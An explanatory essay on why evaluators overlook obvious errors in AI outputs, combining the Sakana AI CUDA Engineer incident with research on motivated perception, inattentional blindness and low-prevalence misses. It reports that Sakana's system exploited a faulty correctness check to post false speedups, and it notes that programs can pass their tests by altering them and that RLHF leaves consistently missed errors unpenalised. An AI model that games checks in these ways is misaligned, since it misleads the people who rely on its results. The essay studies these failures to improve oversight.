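# Why evaluators overlook obvious errors in outputs they hope will succeed

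## What counts as overlooking an obvious error?

AI systems produce code, summaries, essays and research results faster than anyone can check them closely. An evaluator is anyone who decides which of these are good enough to use. Evaluators sometimes approve work containing an error that they would recognise at once if a colleague pointed to it. Psychologists have studied such failures for decades in proofreaders, radiologists and others. The evaluator may have wanted the work to succeed, expected it to, or been paying attention to something else, and an outsider can seldom tell which.

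### The Sakana case

On 20 February 2025 Sakana AI, a Japanese start-up, announced the AI CUDA Engineer, a system that used language models to write and repeatedly improve CUDA kernels, small programs that do the arithmetic of a neural network on Nvidia's graphics processors. Faster kernels make AI cheaper to train and run. The company claimed that its kernels ran common operations 10 to 100 times faster than PyTorch, a widely used software library (Halfacree, 2025, *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*). The project's web page, *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025), gave still higher figures for particular operations: up to 381 times for one, and 147 times for multiplying lower triangular matrices, which are square grids of numbers with only zeros above the diagonal.

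Within about a day, a Twitter user called main_horse tested some of the kernels and found that Sakana's evaluation software had in some cases accepted a kernel without checking that its results were correct. Clark, in the AI research newsletter *Import AI 401*, called some of the kernels "bogus". Sakana confirmed the fault, apologized to readers for its "oversight", tightened its tests and promised a revision. Its chief executive, David Ha, said preliminary results put the true gain nearer 10% to 100%, in a Nikkei Asia story that Techmeme listed as *Sakana CEO David Ha says its AI CUDA Engineer "cheated"*. That September, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, ran a successor system on 200 tasks from KernelBench, the benchmark Sakana had used in February. The average speedup was 3.13 times across all tasks and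 1.49 times after they excluded the flawed ones.

The team could have doubted the result without knowing how the check had failed, because it was much higher than their other results. When Lange and colleagues compared different settings of the system, its kernels for lower triangular multiplication ran at between about 0.4 and 4.5 times PyTorch's speed, against 147 times on the web page. Some spread is normal because different settings lead to different kernels, but the headline figure was more than thirty times the best of these trials. The team also noted that matrix multiplication was hard to speed up because the existing routines are already highly optimised. Skipping the zeros in two triangular matrices saves about five-sixths of the multiplications, which makes a sixfold gain plausible. The rest of a 147-fold gain, a factor of about 25, would have to come from PyTorch running far below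 what the hardware allows.

Specialists can also compare a claimed speed with the physical limit of the chip. *KernelBench v0.1*, from the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab, later worked through such a check. Multiplying two 4,096-by-4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 processor can do at most about 990 trillion per second in the number format the lab chose, so the job needs at least 0.138 milliseconds, and a kernel that seems to finish sooner is not doing the full calculation.

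The team also already knew that a speedup could be false. Halfacree's article, written before the fault became public, mentions that Sakana had thrown out some early results because the system had found a way to cheat. *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, had appeared six days before the announcement and had excluded trivial or abnormal tasks from the same benchmark. Lange and colleagues cited that work and wrote that they had kept all the tasks but had "sanity-checked" their top kernels for accuracy and for trivial code. They revised their report after the discovery, so hindsight may have influenced some of its wording. If their description is right, people checked the best results and still let false ones through.

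One case cannot establish that the team saw what it hoped to see. Nobody gave the same kernels to a second team with nothing to gain. The outsiders had different hopes, but there were also a great many of them, and only one had to find the fault. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how a typical disinterested reader would have done. Mistakes in benchmarking are also common for ordinary reasons. *Why benchmarking is hard*, from Epoch AI, explained that every stage of the process can introduce bugs. In *The benchmarkpocalypse*, the software engineer Luu reported that at least once a week he comes across a large claimed speedup that fails on inspection.

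Wafer, a company that also uses AI to write kernels, provides a contrary case. Its agent appeared to achieve a 104-fold speedup on KernelBench, and the kernel passed the staff's checks. The staff investigated anyway, found that the kernel was reading garbage, and published the episode in Wafer's *Case Study* (2026). They presumably had as much reason as Sakana to want the speedup to be real, but by January 2026 they had much more reason to expect that it wasn't.

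### Who evaluates AI outputs

Sakana's researchers were judging their own system, but other evaluators have different stakes in the output. Companies pay labelers to rate, compare or correct model outputs, often to produce training data. Labelers' income seldom depends on whether an output is good, but it may well depend on how quickly they work and, if the company measures quality by agreement, on how often they agree with other labelers. Laboratory staff have more to gain from a good output, since a strong result can lead to a paper, a product or investment. A developer who has asked a model for code wants it to run so that they can start the next task. Users want their question answered, but they often ask because they do not know the subject, which makes it hard for them to check the reply.

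Some of these interests weigh against approval. A user who acts on a wrong answer suffers the consequences, and Sakana had to apologise publicly for its mistake. But the reward for approving tends to come at once, while the penalty for a miss (accepting an output that contains an error) comes later and only if somebody finds the error.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) also uses labelers' judgments, to train a model to produce outputs that people rate highly. In the standard version, labelers see two responses to the same request and choose the better one. Engineers use many such choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each response a score *r*. They fit the scores so that the probability of a labeler preferring response *x* to response *y* is 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x) − r(y))). Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wider gap gives a more confident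 prediction. The engineers then adjust the original model, over many rounds of trial and error, so that its responses earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for straying too far from its starting point. The procedure compares responses with the truth only through the labelers' judgments, so training does not penalise an error that they consistently miss.

### The test of pointing it out

An obvious error is one that the same evaluator would recognise, without new knowledge, once somebody pointed it out. Suppose a model summarises a medical trial and writes that "12 of 40 patients, or 20%, improved". Anyone who can do the division will see, once it is pointed out, that the figure should be 30%. If the summary also names the wrong enzyme as the drug's target, a pharmacologist would spot the mistake, but a lay reader would miss it even after careful reading. The second error is not obvious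 to the lay reader, and approving it reflects a lack of knowledge. A better-informed evaluator or a reference book would help, but telling the lay reader to look harder would not.

Whether an error is obvious therefore depends on the person. An obvious error can still be hard to find. A reader may take an hour to find a missing "not" on page 60 of a contract, yet recognise the mistake as soon as they see it.

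In an experiment, a researcher who applies the test by announcing "this percentage is wrong" may supply the missing knowledge, and some people will agree with any confident correction. It is safer to point to the passage and ask whether it is right, and to do the same with some sound passages, so that people who always agree there is an error score badly. In the Sakana case, the result is mixed. A kernel engineer already knew enough to recognise the implausible speed, but finding its cause, which lay in the evaluation code, took testing.

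### Where an error gets lost

An error must pass through four steps to reach someone who can act on it, and an evaluator can fail at any of them.

1. The evaluator does not look at it. She reads the summary's opening and conclusion and never reaches the sentence about the 40 patients.
2. She looks but does not notice. Her eyes pass over "12 of 40 patients, or 20%" and nothing strikes her as odd.
3. She notices but explains it away. Twenty per cent seems low, and she supposes that the model left out patients who had dropped out of the trial.
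4. She recognises the error but does not report it. Flagging it would mean filling in a form, or annoying the person who is waiting for the summary.

All four end in the same approval, so researchers need more than a record of final decisions to tell them apart. An eye tracker can show whether a reader's gaze reached the sentence. Asking readers to think aloud, or to write down anything that gave them pause, can bring out doubts they later dismissed. Asking them privately after the official rating may reveal errors they noticed but didn't report. Only the second step, and perhaps part of the third, could strictly be called a failure of perception. Sakana checked its top kernels, so its staff are unlikely to have simply failed to look at those, but nothing the company published shows whether they missed the discrepancies or found reasons to discount them.

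### Suspicion and skill

An evaluator can avoid misses by rejecting everything, so judging an evaluator requires also counting false alarms, the cases in which they flag an error in a sound output. Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for radar and psychologists later adopted, uses both counts.

The theory assumes that each output gives the evaluator some amount of evidence of a fault. Flawed outputs give more on average, but the amounts vary and the two ranges overlap. The evaluator flags an output when the evidence passes a threshold. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the averages for flawed and sound outputs, in standard deviations. The criterion, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. Researchers estimate both from the hit rate, which is the share of flawed outputs that the evaluator flags, and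 the false alarm rate, which is the share of sound ones:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A positive c means the evaluator needs a lot of evidence before flagging anything, and a negative c means the evaluator flags things on little evidence.

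| Grader | Flawed outputs caught | Sound outputs wrongly flagged | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 10% | 1.8 | 0.38 |
| B | 84% | 21% | 1.8 | −0.09 |
| C | 84% | 10% | 2.3 | 0.14 |
| A, approving half the outputs unread | 35% | 5% | 1.3 | 1.02 |

For Grader A, z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which gives a d′ of 1.80 and a c of 0.38. Grader B has the same d′, so B is no better at telling flawed outputs from sound ones. B catches more flawed outputs because B is more willing to flag any output. In a batch of 1,000 outputs of which 50 are flawed, B would catch seven more flawed outputs than A and wrongly flag about 105 more sound ones. Grader C, who catches as many flawed outputs as B with as few false alarms as A, is more skilled than either.

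The last row shows that a higher c doesn't always mean a more lenient standard. If A approves half the outputs unread, both rates halve, and the formulas give a lower sensitivity and a much higher criterion, even though A applies the same standard as before to the outputs A reads. The formulas also assume bell curves of equal width, and they don't work when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%. They require a false-alarm rate, which is rarely known in real incidents. For example, nobody knows how many sound kernels Sakana's staff wrongly rejected, so we can't calculate their d′ or c.

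### Hope, expectation and inattention

Hope is wanting the output to be right, while expectation is believing that it probably is. People can have either without the other. A researcher may hope for a result she thinks is unlikely, and a reviewer may be sure that a rival's paper is sound while wishing it were not. Evaluators can also be inattentive without hope or expectation, simply because their attention is limited and they are occupied with something else.

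Expectation and stakes can have exactly the same effect on the criterion. An evaluator who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should set

c = ln(β) / d′, where β = (share of sound outputs ÷ share of flawed outputs) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

With a d′ of 1.8, equal numbers of sound and flawed outputs, and both kinds of mistake equally bad, the best c is 0. If only one output in 20 is flawed, β is 19 and the best c rises to about 1.64. An evaluator with that criterion misses about 77% of the flawed outputs but still makes as few mistakes overall as possible given the evidence. The best c is also 1.64 if the numbers are equal but rejecting a good output is 19 times as bad for the evaluator as passing a flawed one. The first evaluator expects success and the second has a stake in it, but their ratings would look alike. Hope might also change how the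 evidence looks to an evaluator, but the criterion alone cannot reveal that either.

To separate the explanations, experimenters have to vary one thing at a time. They can change what evaluators gain from a success while telling everyone the same failure rate, or change the failure rate and keep the rewards the same. They can also give people a second task, or direct their gaze to the faulty passage, without changing what they hope or believe. No one controlled these factors at Sakana. The team wanted large speedups, had reason to expect more after seeing many modest ones, and had an archive of about 30,000 kernels, far more than six authors could read carefully.

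## Do people see what they hope to see?

Motivated perception is the claim that wanting something to be true changes what a person sees, as well as what they conclude or say about it. If hope works this way, an evaluator could look straight at an error and not see it, and neither a warning nor a bonus for strictness would help much. If hope only changes where she looks or what she reports, the people running the evaluation can do more about it.

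In 1947 Bruner and Goodman reported that children saw coins as larger than cardboard discs of the same size, and that poor children saw the coins as larger than rich children did. Many similar claims followed and became known as the New Look. Firestone and Scholl (2016) recount in *Cognition does not affect perception* that later researchers could reproduce the coin effect only when people judged the coins from memory, and that interest in the New Look had faded by the 1970s.

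### The seal and the smoothie

Balcetis and Dunning helped revive the idea with *See What You Want to See* (2006), which reported five experiments on Cornell University students. In one, students smelled two drinks, fresh orange juice and a lumpy green "organic veggie smoothie". The experimenter explained that a computer would pick a letter or a number to decide which one they had to drink. For about half the students a letter meant juice, and for the rest a number did. The computer then flashed, for 0.4 seconds, a figure that could be read as B or 13, and appeared to crash. The experimenter acted surprised and asked whether anything had come up on the screen.

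The researchers left out 25 of the 88 students, 15 of them because they had noticed that the figure was ambiguous. Of the 50 remaining students who named a character, 41 named the one that would get them the juice.

Some students may have lied about what they saw. To check, the researchers repeated the procedure on 28 students with a plain B or a plain 13, and all 28 reported it correctly, even when it meant drinking the smoothie. So the students were not willing to lie outright, although choosing the more convenient of two defensible readings is a much smaller lie. The check also matters for obvious errors, which usually have only one correct reading, because hope did not change the students' answers when the figure was clear.

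The other four experiments used a line drawing that looks like either the head of a horse (later writers often call it a donkey) or a whole seal. In three of them, students played a game in which farm animals won points and sea animals lost them, or the reverse. The drawing appeared last, for one second, and determined whether they got something pleasant or unpleasant. Most people see the horse more readily, so the useful comparison is how many students in each group reported a seal.

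| What was at stake | Reported a seal when sea animals were the good outcome | Reported a seal when farm animals were the good outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Sweets or canned beans | 73% | 33% |
| Nothing (a control for the sweets game) | 30% | 35% |
| Juice or smoothie | 33% | 16% |
| Watching or performing karaoke | 23% | 3% |
| Juice or smoothie, with the good outcome reversed after viewing | 29% | 0% |

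The control group helps separate hope from expectation. The game gave students a run of losing animals just before the drawing, and some may have felt that a winning animal was due. Students in the control group saw the same run but had nothing to gain, and they showed no bias.

Balcetis and Dunning also looked for hard-to-fake signs of what the students had seen. After the drawing, two answer boxes appeared, and a hidden camera recorded which one each student looked at first. Among those hoping for a farm animal, 63% looked first at the "farm animal" box, compared with 31% of those hoping for a sea creature. This fits with the two groups having seen different animals, but people may also look first at the answer they want to give.

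In the karaoke experiment, some students did a word-recognition task straight after seeing the drawing. Those hoping for a farm animal recognised words such as "saddle" 318 milliseconds faster than words such as "flipper", and those hoping for a sea animal were 105 milliseconds faster with the sea words. Other students, who did the task before the drawing appeared, showed smaller differences of 73 and 85 milliseconds. But the students' speed with the words had almost no correlation (0.05) with the animal they reported, which is odd if both depend on what they saw.

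The last row of the table comes from the cleverest of the five designs, in which the experimenter said, after the drawing had gone, that she had made a mistake and the *other* kind of animal would earn the juice. Students who had seen both animals and were choosing the profitable one should now have switched. Instead, all 13 who had first hoped for a farm animal reported a horse, although it now meant the smoothie. Of the 14 who had first hoped for a sea animal, four reported a seal, eight a horse and two nothing. This is good evidence that students weren't calculating their answers when they reported them, but it rests on the four who reported a seal. It also doesn't show how hope had its effect while the drawing was on the screen, since a second is long enough to look at one part of it more than another.

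### Betting on a face

In the seal game, the answer that students hoped for was usually also the one that paid. Psychologists at Stanford University later separated the two. They put 30 people in a brain scanner and showed them pictures that blended a face with an indoor or outdoor scene. Participants earned 10 cents each time they correctly said which of the two was stronger. Before each picture, a supposed teammate bet 40 cents on "face" or "scene", and the participant won or lost the same amount. The bet's outcome depended on the picture's actual make-up, not on the participant's answer. Participants knew that the bets carried no information, since exactly half were right, so they should have ignored them to earn as much as possible.

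People reported "scene" more often when a teammate had bet on a scene. They reported it less often when the bet came from an opponent, whose success would cost them money, so reading the word "scene" can't by itself explain the bias. The more biased participants also earned less (a correlation of −0.49), and a second group of 28 people, tested outside the scanner, showed the same bias.

The team then fitted a drift diffusion model, which uses both the answers and the time people take to give them. The model assumes that evidence *x* builds up from a starting point between two boundaries, one for each answer, and that the person answers when *x* reaches a boundary. In each short interval *dt*, the evidence changes by

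dx = v dt + noise

where *v*, the drift rate, depends on how much face or scene the picture contains. Hope could move the starting point closer to the welcome answer, which then needs less evidence. It could also change *v*, so that evidence for the welcome answer builds up faster. The two changes affect the spread of response times differently, which allows researchers to estimate them separately. The version with both changes fitted best, though only slightly better than the version in which hope changed *v* alone.

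The team interpreted a shift in the starting point as a bias in responding and a change in *v* as a bias in perception. Brain activity partly supported this interpretation. A program trained to tell from activity in the visual areas whether someone was looking at a face or a scene was also biased towards the category the person was hoping for, most strongly in people whose answers were most biased. *A neurocomputational account of motivated seeing*, a review of this research, also concludes that motivation biases perception and action through different brain systems.

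This has two problems. If a person's tendency to favour one response grows while they are deciding, that would also show up as a change in *v*. Each picture also stayed up for as long as four seconds, and people could look wherever they liked. Someone hoping for a face might have spent the time looking at its eyes, and that alone would alter activity in the visual areas.

### Changing the input

Firestone and Scholl argued that none of the hundreds of studies reporting such effects, including the seal experiments, gave convincing evidence that thoughts or desires alter perception itself. They distinguish changes in the input, meaning what reaches the eye, from changes in how the visual system processes it. People who want darkness can close their eyes, and their wish then changes what they see, but only by cutting off the light. Looking at one part of a picture also changes the input, and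 Firestone and Scholl raise the same issue for shifts of attention.

Firestone and Scholl also showed how an apparent change in perception can be a change in judgment. An earlier study had found that people who recalled an unethical act rated the room as darker on a numerical scale. Firestone and Scholl replaced the numbers with patches of grey. If the room really looked darker, the patches would look darker too, and the effect should cancel out. Those who recalled an unethical act still chose a darker patch, so the effect could not have been perceptual.

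This test works only for distortions that would also affect the measuring scale, so it cannot show what the Cornell students saw. Researchers still need to rule out changes in what people report and in what they look at before claiming that hope has altered perception. A student who badly wanted to see a seal could have glimpsed something unclear and called it a seal, or looked mainly at the part of the drawing that most resembles one.

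### Following the eyes

Wolf, Lappe and Riddell (2026), in *Motivation biases behavior but not perception*, tested both possibilities in four experiments at the University of Münster.

In the first, 60 people moved their eyes across a screen towards a grey disc. As their eyes moved, the disc split into two, one above the other. For about 0.3 seconds each disc showed visual noise, and half of the discs had a digit hidden in the noise. Participants then said whether one of the discs had contained a digit. They earned the digit's value in points for a correct "yes" and five points for a correct "no", and lost five for a mistake. One location mostly had high digits and the other mostly low ones. Participants knew which was which, so they had a reason to hope for a digit at the high-value location.

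Sensitivity to the digits averaged 0.63 at the high-value location and 0.45 at the other, a difference that just missed statistical significance. On average, people's eyes also landed about 0.3 degrees closer to the high-value disc, and people whose eyes landed closer to it did better there and worse at the other disc. After the researchers adjusted for where each person's eyes landed, no difference in sensitivity remained, and the data were about seven times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. The adjustment was statistical because people chose where to look. A separate test of attention found no preference for either location, but it came before the discs appeared and could have missed a later shift in attention.

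People were also somewhat more inclined to say "yes" at the high-value location. The criterion measure doesn't show whether this was a change in what they saw or in how they answered. The change may not have involved hope, because a correct "yes" was usually worth more there.

The second experiment tested whether a reward changes what people see or only what they report. Twenty people watched two dots cross the screen, one after the other, and said which had moved faster. Their eyes followed each dot in a smooth movement called pursuit, whose speed depends closely on how fast the dot *appears* to move. Researchers can measure pursuit without asking people to report anything. Without any special reward, the eye movements and the spoken judgments agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.95. The researchers then offered half the participants 10 cents for correctly saying that the first dot was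 faster but only 1 cent for correctly choosing the second, and reversed the amounts for the other half. A reward that made a dot look faster should also have made the eyes follow it faster, while a reward that changed only the answers should have left the eye movements unchanged.

People's answers shifted towards the better-paid dot by an average of 1.75 degrees per second, when the standard dot moved at 8 degrees per second. Their eye movements shifted by 0.04 degrees per second, which is indistinguishable from zero, so they reported a difference in speed that their eye movements didn't show.

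This is the most direct evidence that a reward can change reports without changing perception, but it is less clear that the effect involves hope. Naming the dot that pays 10 cents makes financial sense whenever its chance of being right is above 1 in 11, so someone who cannot tell which dot was faster will earn more on average by naming that one. A person with no feelings about the dots would shift their answers in the same way. In the Stanford experiment the bonus did not depend on the answer, so this calculation could not have produced the bias. Nobody has yet reported the pursuit test with a bonus of that kind. Pursuit and perception can also differ in some conditions, as Wolf and colleagues acknowledge, and with 20 people a modest shift in the eye movements could have gone undetected.

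The last two experiments returned to ambiguous pictures, including the seal, the B/13 figure and blends of faces with houses. Sixteen people looked at them freely and pressed a button whenever the version they saw flipped. Their gaze usually began to move about 0.3 seconds before the flip, though much closer to it for the B/13 figure. When the researchers asked them to try to see one version, they looked at different places for different versions, although nobody had mentioned eye movements.

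Another 24 people had to keep their eyes on a point chosen by the researchers, and the picture vanished if they looked away. Where they looked changed what they saw. When they looked between the face's eyes, the face and house seemed equally strong in a blend that was 43% face. When they looked at a prominent part of the house, the blend had to be 49% face. Across the four drawings, people also tended to see the version that matched the point they were looking at.

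So gaze can change what people see in the kinds of picture used to argue for motivated perception. But participants in these two experiments had no stake in what they saw, so the experiments cannot show that gaze produced the earlier results. The effect of forced gaze was also not statistically significant for the seal drawing alone, which Balcetis and Dunning used in four of their five experiments. A more decisive test would give people a stake in seeing the seal while keeping their gaze fixed.

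The 120 participants were all students at one university, and the tasks involved dots, digits and drawings. Only the first experiment was preregistered. I therefore put more weight on the positive findings, that rewards change where people look and what they answer, than on the title's claim that motivation does not affect perception.

### Real supporters, flashed pictures

Football fans care who wins without being paid to, and an offside call has a right answer. *The impact of team preferences on soccer offside judgments in laypersons* (Wühr, Fasold and Memmert, 2020) describes an experiment in which fans of two rival German clubs, Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04, judged pictures of a match between them. In each picture, a forward was either slightly ahead of the last defender, which is offside, or level with or behind him, which is not. Each picture appeared for about a tenth of a second,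 which left almost no time to look around.

Their first result was hard to interpret because the blue Schalke shirts stood out from the background more than the yellow Dortmund ones, and both groups judged blue forwards more accurately. The researchers matched the contrast and tested 60 more supporters. This time team loyalty had no detectable effect on sensitivity, but it did affect the criterion. Schalke fans needed more evidence before they called their own forward offside (a criterion of 0.32, against 0.09 for a Dortmund forward). Dortmund fans showed a smaller bias in favour of their own team, which was not significant on its own. A supporter with the Schalke fans' average scores would miss about 11% of offsides by their own side and 6% of those by the rival. The bias appeared mainly when the forward was only a millimetre past the defender on the screen. Around nine in ten participants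 said they had favoured neither team.

Wühr and colleagues conclude that loyalty changed the fans' responses but not their perception. The criterion cannot establish that, for the same reason as in the digit experiment. The study does show a bias, though, and neither pay nor gaze is likely to explain it, because the fans earned nothing for their answers and had little time to move their eyes. The fans had chosen their own clubs, so they may also have differed in other ways.

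Gaze may also matter less in a real match than the Münster experiments suggest. Huff and colleagues found that Dortmund and Bayern Munich supporters reacted with different emotions during the 2013 Champions League final, but found no difference in their eye movements.

### From pictures to text

None of these experiments involved reading, so any conclusion about AI outputs is an inference. The most plausible is that hope affects which parts of an output people read closely and how they report parts they are unsure about. An engineer hoping for a faster program might study the timings and skim the test that checks its results. A researcher who finds an odd percentage in a summary she wants to use might attribute it to rounding and not mention it.

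Gaze may have a larger effect in reading than in these experiments, because a reader can make out only a few words at a time and a long output gives her many more chances to look elsewhere than a drawing that disappears after a second. But most text has to be read in order, which limits how much hope can affect where she looks, and she can go back and check.

The kind of error should matter too. Hope affected judgments of blended images, an ambiguous drawing of two animals and forwards who were barely offside, but not of a plain B. An error like "12 of 40 patients, or 20%" is closer to the plain B, at least for a reader who does the division, while a chart whose upward trend might be noise is closer to the ambiguous drawing. If that comparison holds, hope explains generous readings of doubtful results better than it explains why an evaluator misses a plain mistake in a sentence they have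 read.

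## How can someone look straight at an error and not notice it?

Even an evaluator who isn't hoping for an output to succeed can look at an obvious mistake without noticing it, because her attention is on something else. Psychologists call this inattentional blindness. In the best-known demonstration, people watch a video and count how many times the players in white shirts pass a basketball. About half fail to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game.

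Those viewers had no reason to look for a gorilla. Evaluators know that outputs may contain errors, and some are experts in the subject, so experiments on professionals doing familiar work are a better guide.

### A gorilla in the lung scans

Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to look through five sets of CT images for lung nodules, small growths that may be cancerous. They had added a picture of a gorilla, 48 times the size of an average nodule, to the last set. Twenty of the radiologists did not report it, and an eye tracker showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. The study also tested 25 people without medical training, and all of them missed it.

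Radiologists also miss medically important findings when their attention is on something else. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* (Hults, Ding and colleagues, 2024) describes a study in which 50 radiologists searched chest scans for lung nodules. The last scan also showed a large breast mass and swollen lymph nodes. Two-thirds of the radiologists failed to report the mass, and 30% failed to report the lymph nodes. The mass lay outside the chest wall, where nobody would look for a lung nodule.

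What people notice depends partly on what they are looking for. In laboratory experiments, people who were tracking black shapes noticed an unexpected dark grey shape more often than a light grey one, while people tracking white shapes did the opposite. An evaluator checking a program for security flaws might similarly notice an unrelated bug that resembles a security flaw, but overlook a wrong unit in the output.

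People can also miss more when they have a second task. In another study that Hults and colleagues cover, surgeons watched a video of an operation in which someone had left a swab at the edge of the picture. Among those who only watched, 47% noticed the swab, compared with 8% of those who had to count the movements of two instruments. Both groups noticed a stray suture in the centre about 90% of the time, so the extra task mainly affected what they saw at the edges.

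Tools that direct attention can also make people overlook problems. Surgeons and trainees steered a camera through a model head more accurately when the screen outlined the anatomy. But only 1 of the 15 who saw the outlines noticed either of two unexpected problems, a loose screw and a displaced optic nerve, compared with 12 of the 17 who had an ordinary view. Two larger studies had similar results, but the swab study found no effect of such outlines. In the survey reported in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 25% of developers said they used AI to decide which code changes deserved their attention. Nobody has tested whether they then miss more problems in the other changes.

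### An odd sentence in a written report

Most AI outputs are text, and people read text differently from scans. In *Don’t blink*, Kates, Perche and colleagues (2021) gave 90 doctors 12 minutes to read four written radiology reports. The doctors had to describe any abnormalities, say how serious they were and suggest what to do next. In one report, the researchers had inserted a sentence that did not belong between two sentences about the bones.

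Forty-six of the doctors got the sentence "The pupils were equal, round, and reactive to light", which describes an eye examination result that a body scan could not show. Ten of them (22%) noticed it. The other 44 got "Don't blink, don't even blink, blink and you're dead", a line from the television series *Doctor Who*, and 33 (75%) noticed it. In a pilot test, people told to look for the inserted text found it readily, so it counts as an obvious error.

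Errors in AI outputs are usually more like the sentence about pupils than the television quote. Language models write in the vocabulary and tone of the subject, so a false statement looks much like the true ones around it.

The figure of 22% is probably too low, though. Kates and colleagues counted doctors as noticing the sentence only if they marked or mentioned it, and never asked them directly. The sentence reported normal pupils, so a doctor who noticed it might have seen no reason to write it down, whereas doctors would be more likely to comment on a line about death in the middle of a bone report. The sentence was also in the body of the report, and without an eye tracker the study could not distinguish doctors who looked at it without noticing it from those who skipped to the conclusions.

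Some doctors noticed the inserted sentence but did little about it. Of the 43 who spotted either insertion, only one wrote that they would contact the radiology department, and another wrote "ha, ha, ha" in the margin.

### Is it really inattentional blindness?

Hults and colleagues found 14 papers on inattentional blindness in medicine and judged them by three criteria. The object must be entirely unexpected, people must be able to do their main task without noticing it, and the researchers must measure noticing directly, for instance by asking. Most of the papers did not fully meet all three. Many used several unexpected objects, and anyone who spots one will start looking for others. The gorilla study was among those that met the criteria best, and its only listed weakness was that the researchers did not specify exactly which answers counted as noticing. The review did not cover the experiment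 with written reports, which would fail the third criterion.

Hults and colleagues concluded that surgeons, radiologists and nurses clearly miss important things while concentrating on something else. They were less sure that inattentional blindness was the cause, because many of the professionals knew that other problems might turn up and may have kept some attention free for them, which psychologists call divided attention.

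The distinction between doing well on attention tasks and noticing the unexpected matters when choosing evaluators. People who do well on tests of cognitive ability are better at dividing their attention, and conscientious airport screeners miss fewer targets. But an analysis of 74 groups of people found little sign that cognitive ability predicts who will notice something truly unexpected. Findings on experience are mixed. In a simulated traffic stop, 33% of experienced police officers failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. But when a patient moved his head in a video of an operation, 58% of anaesthetists failed to notice, compared with 17% of medical students.

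Since evaluators know outputs can be wrong, they probably miss most errors because their attention is divided or their search is incomplete. Strict inattentional blindness is more likely with a type of error nobody has anticipated, such as a program that passes its tests by altering them.

Telling people what type of error to look for can help them a great deal. In one study, neuroradiologists doing routine readings missed lesions in 21 of 60 patients known to have them. Two radiologists told to look for that type of lesion found at least one in an average of 55.5 of the 60. Without a count of false alarms, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from a greater willingness to report lesions. A list of common errors could help an evaluator in the same way, but the evaluator would pay less attention to errors that are not on it.

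Some misses also look more obvious afterwards than they were. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) reports that 60% to 80% of radiologists' errors are failures to identify an abnormality that was visible in retrospect. But knowing the outcome makes an abnormality easier to see. In one study, radiologists re-examined earlier mammograms of women later diagnosed with breast cancer. They found signs of cancer in 41% of the images when they did not know the outcome and in 75% when they did. The same hindsight could make a mistake in an AI output seem impossible to overlook once a user has complained about it.

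### A trace of what people missed

People who say they noticed nothing may have seen more than they report. Nartker, Firestone and colleagues tested this in five experiments with a total of 25,000 participants (*Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness*, 2025). In the first, people judged which arm of a briefly flashed cross was longer. On the fourth trial, a red line also appeared to the left or right. 28.6% said no when asked whether they had noticed anything unusual.

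The researchers then told everyone that there had been a line and asked which side it was on. Of the people who had just denied noticing anything, 63.6% chose the correct side, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. If some of them knew the side and the rest guessed, about 27% knew. Alternatively, most of them may have had a faint impression that made their guesses slightly better. The group result fits either explanation. The researchers found a similar trace of the line's colour in a second experiment, and in a third they found one even among people who were confident they had noticed nothing.

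Nartker and colleagues measured a false-alarm rate by showing some participants no extra object. In their last experiment, 7% of these participants said they had noticed something, compared with 71% of those who were shown an object. That gives a criterion of 0.45, which means people leaned towards answering "no". They may have doubted that they could describe the object, or worried that noticing it would suggest they had neglected their task.

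These results make the word "blindness" seem too strong, at least for some people. They do not show that the radiologists had actually seen the gorilla, because missing a line flashed for a fifth of a second is very different from missing the gorilla. A journal reviewer of the paper by Nartker and colleagues called its conclusion "modest but important" and tied it to poor methods of collecting reports after the event. Memory further complicates the question. Rensink (2025), in *Basic Characteristics of Inattentional Blindness*, asks whether people fail to experience the object or experience it but forget it before anyone asks.

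An evaluator with a faint sense that something was off may answer "no" when asked whether she found any errors, because after a "yes" she would have to say what they were. She might do better if asked which paragraph she trusted least. This is an inference from experiments with flashed lines, but it would be easy to test.

### When errors become rare

Evaluators also miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, a pattern called the low-prevalence effect. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues asked people to search for tools in artificial baggage images. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did (recounted in Kunar, 2022, *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*).

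People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear, both in the laboratory and outside it. When researchers slipped mammograms known to contain cancer into a clinic's normal workload, where cancer is rare, trained readers missed 30% of the cancers. Drivers are also less likely to notice road hazards when these become rare.

Suppose evaluators of AI outputs missed errors at the same rates as the people in Wolfe's experiment. These would be the numbers for 1,000 outputs with at most one error each.

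| Outputs with an error | Errors in 1,000 outputs | Share missed | Errors missed | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 | 465 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 | 84 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 | 7 |

When a model improves, evaluators therefore miss fewer errors in total, but they also catch a smaller share of the errors it makes. If the model's error rate falls tenfold, from 10% to 1%, missed errors fall only about fivefold, from 16 to 3. And if the company then uses the model for six times as much work, its evaluators will miss more errors than before. Doing well on a test set full of errors also doesn't mean that evaluators will do as well in their normal work.

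These miss rates come from images, not text, so the table is an illustration and not a forecast.

### A stricter standard or a shorter search?

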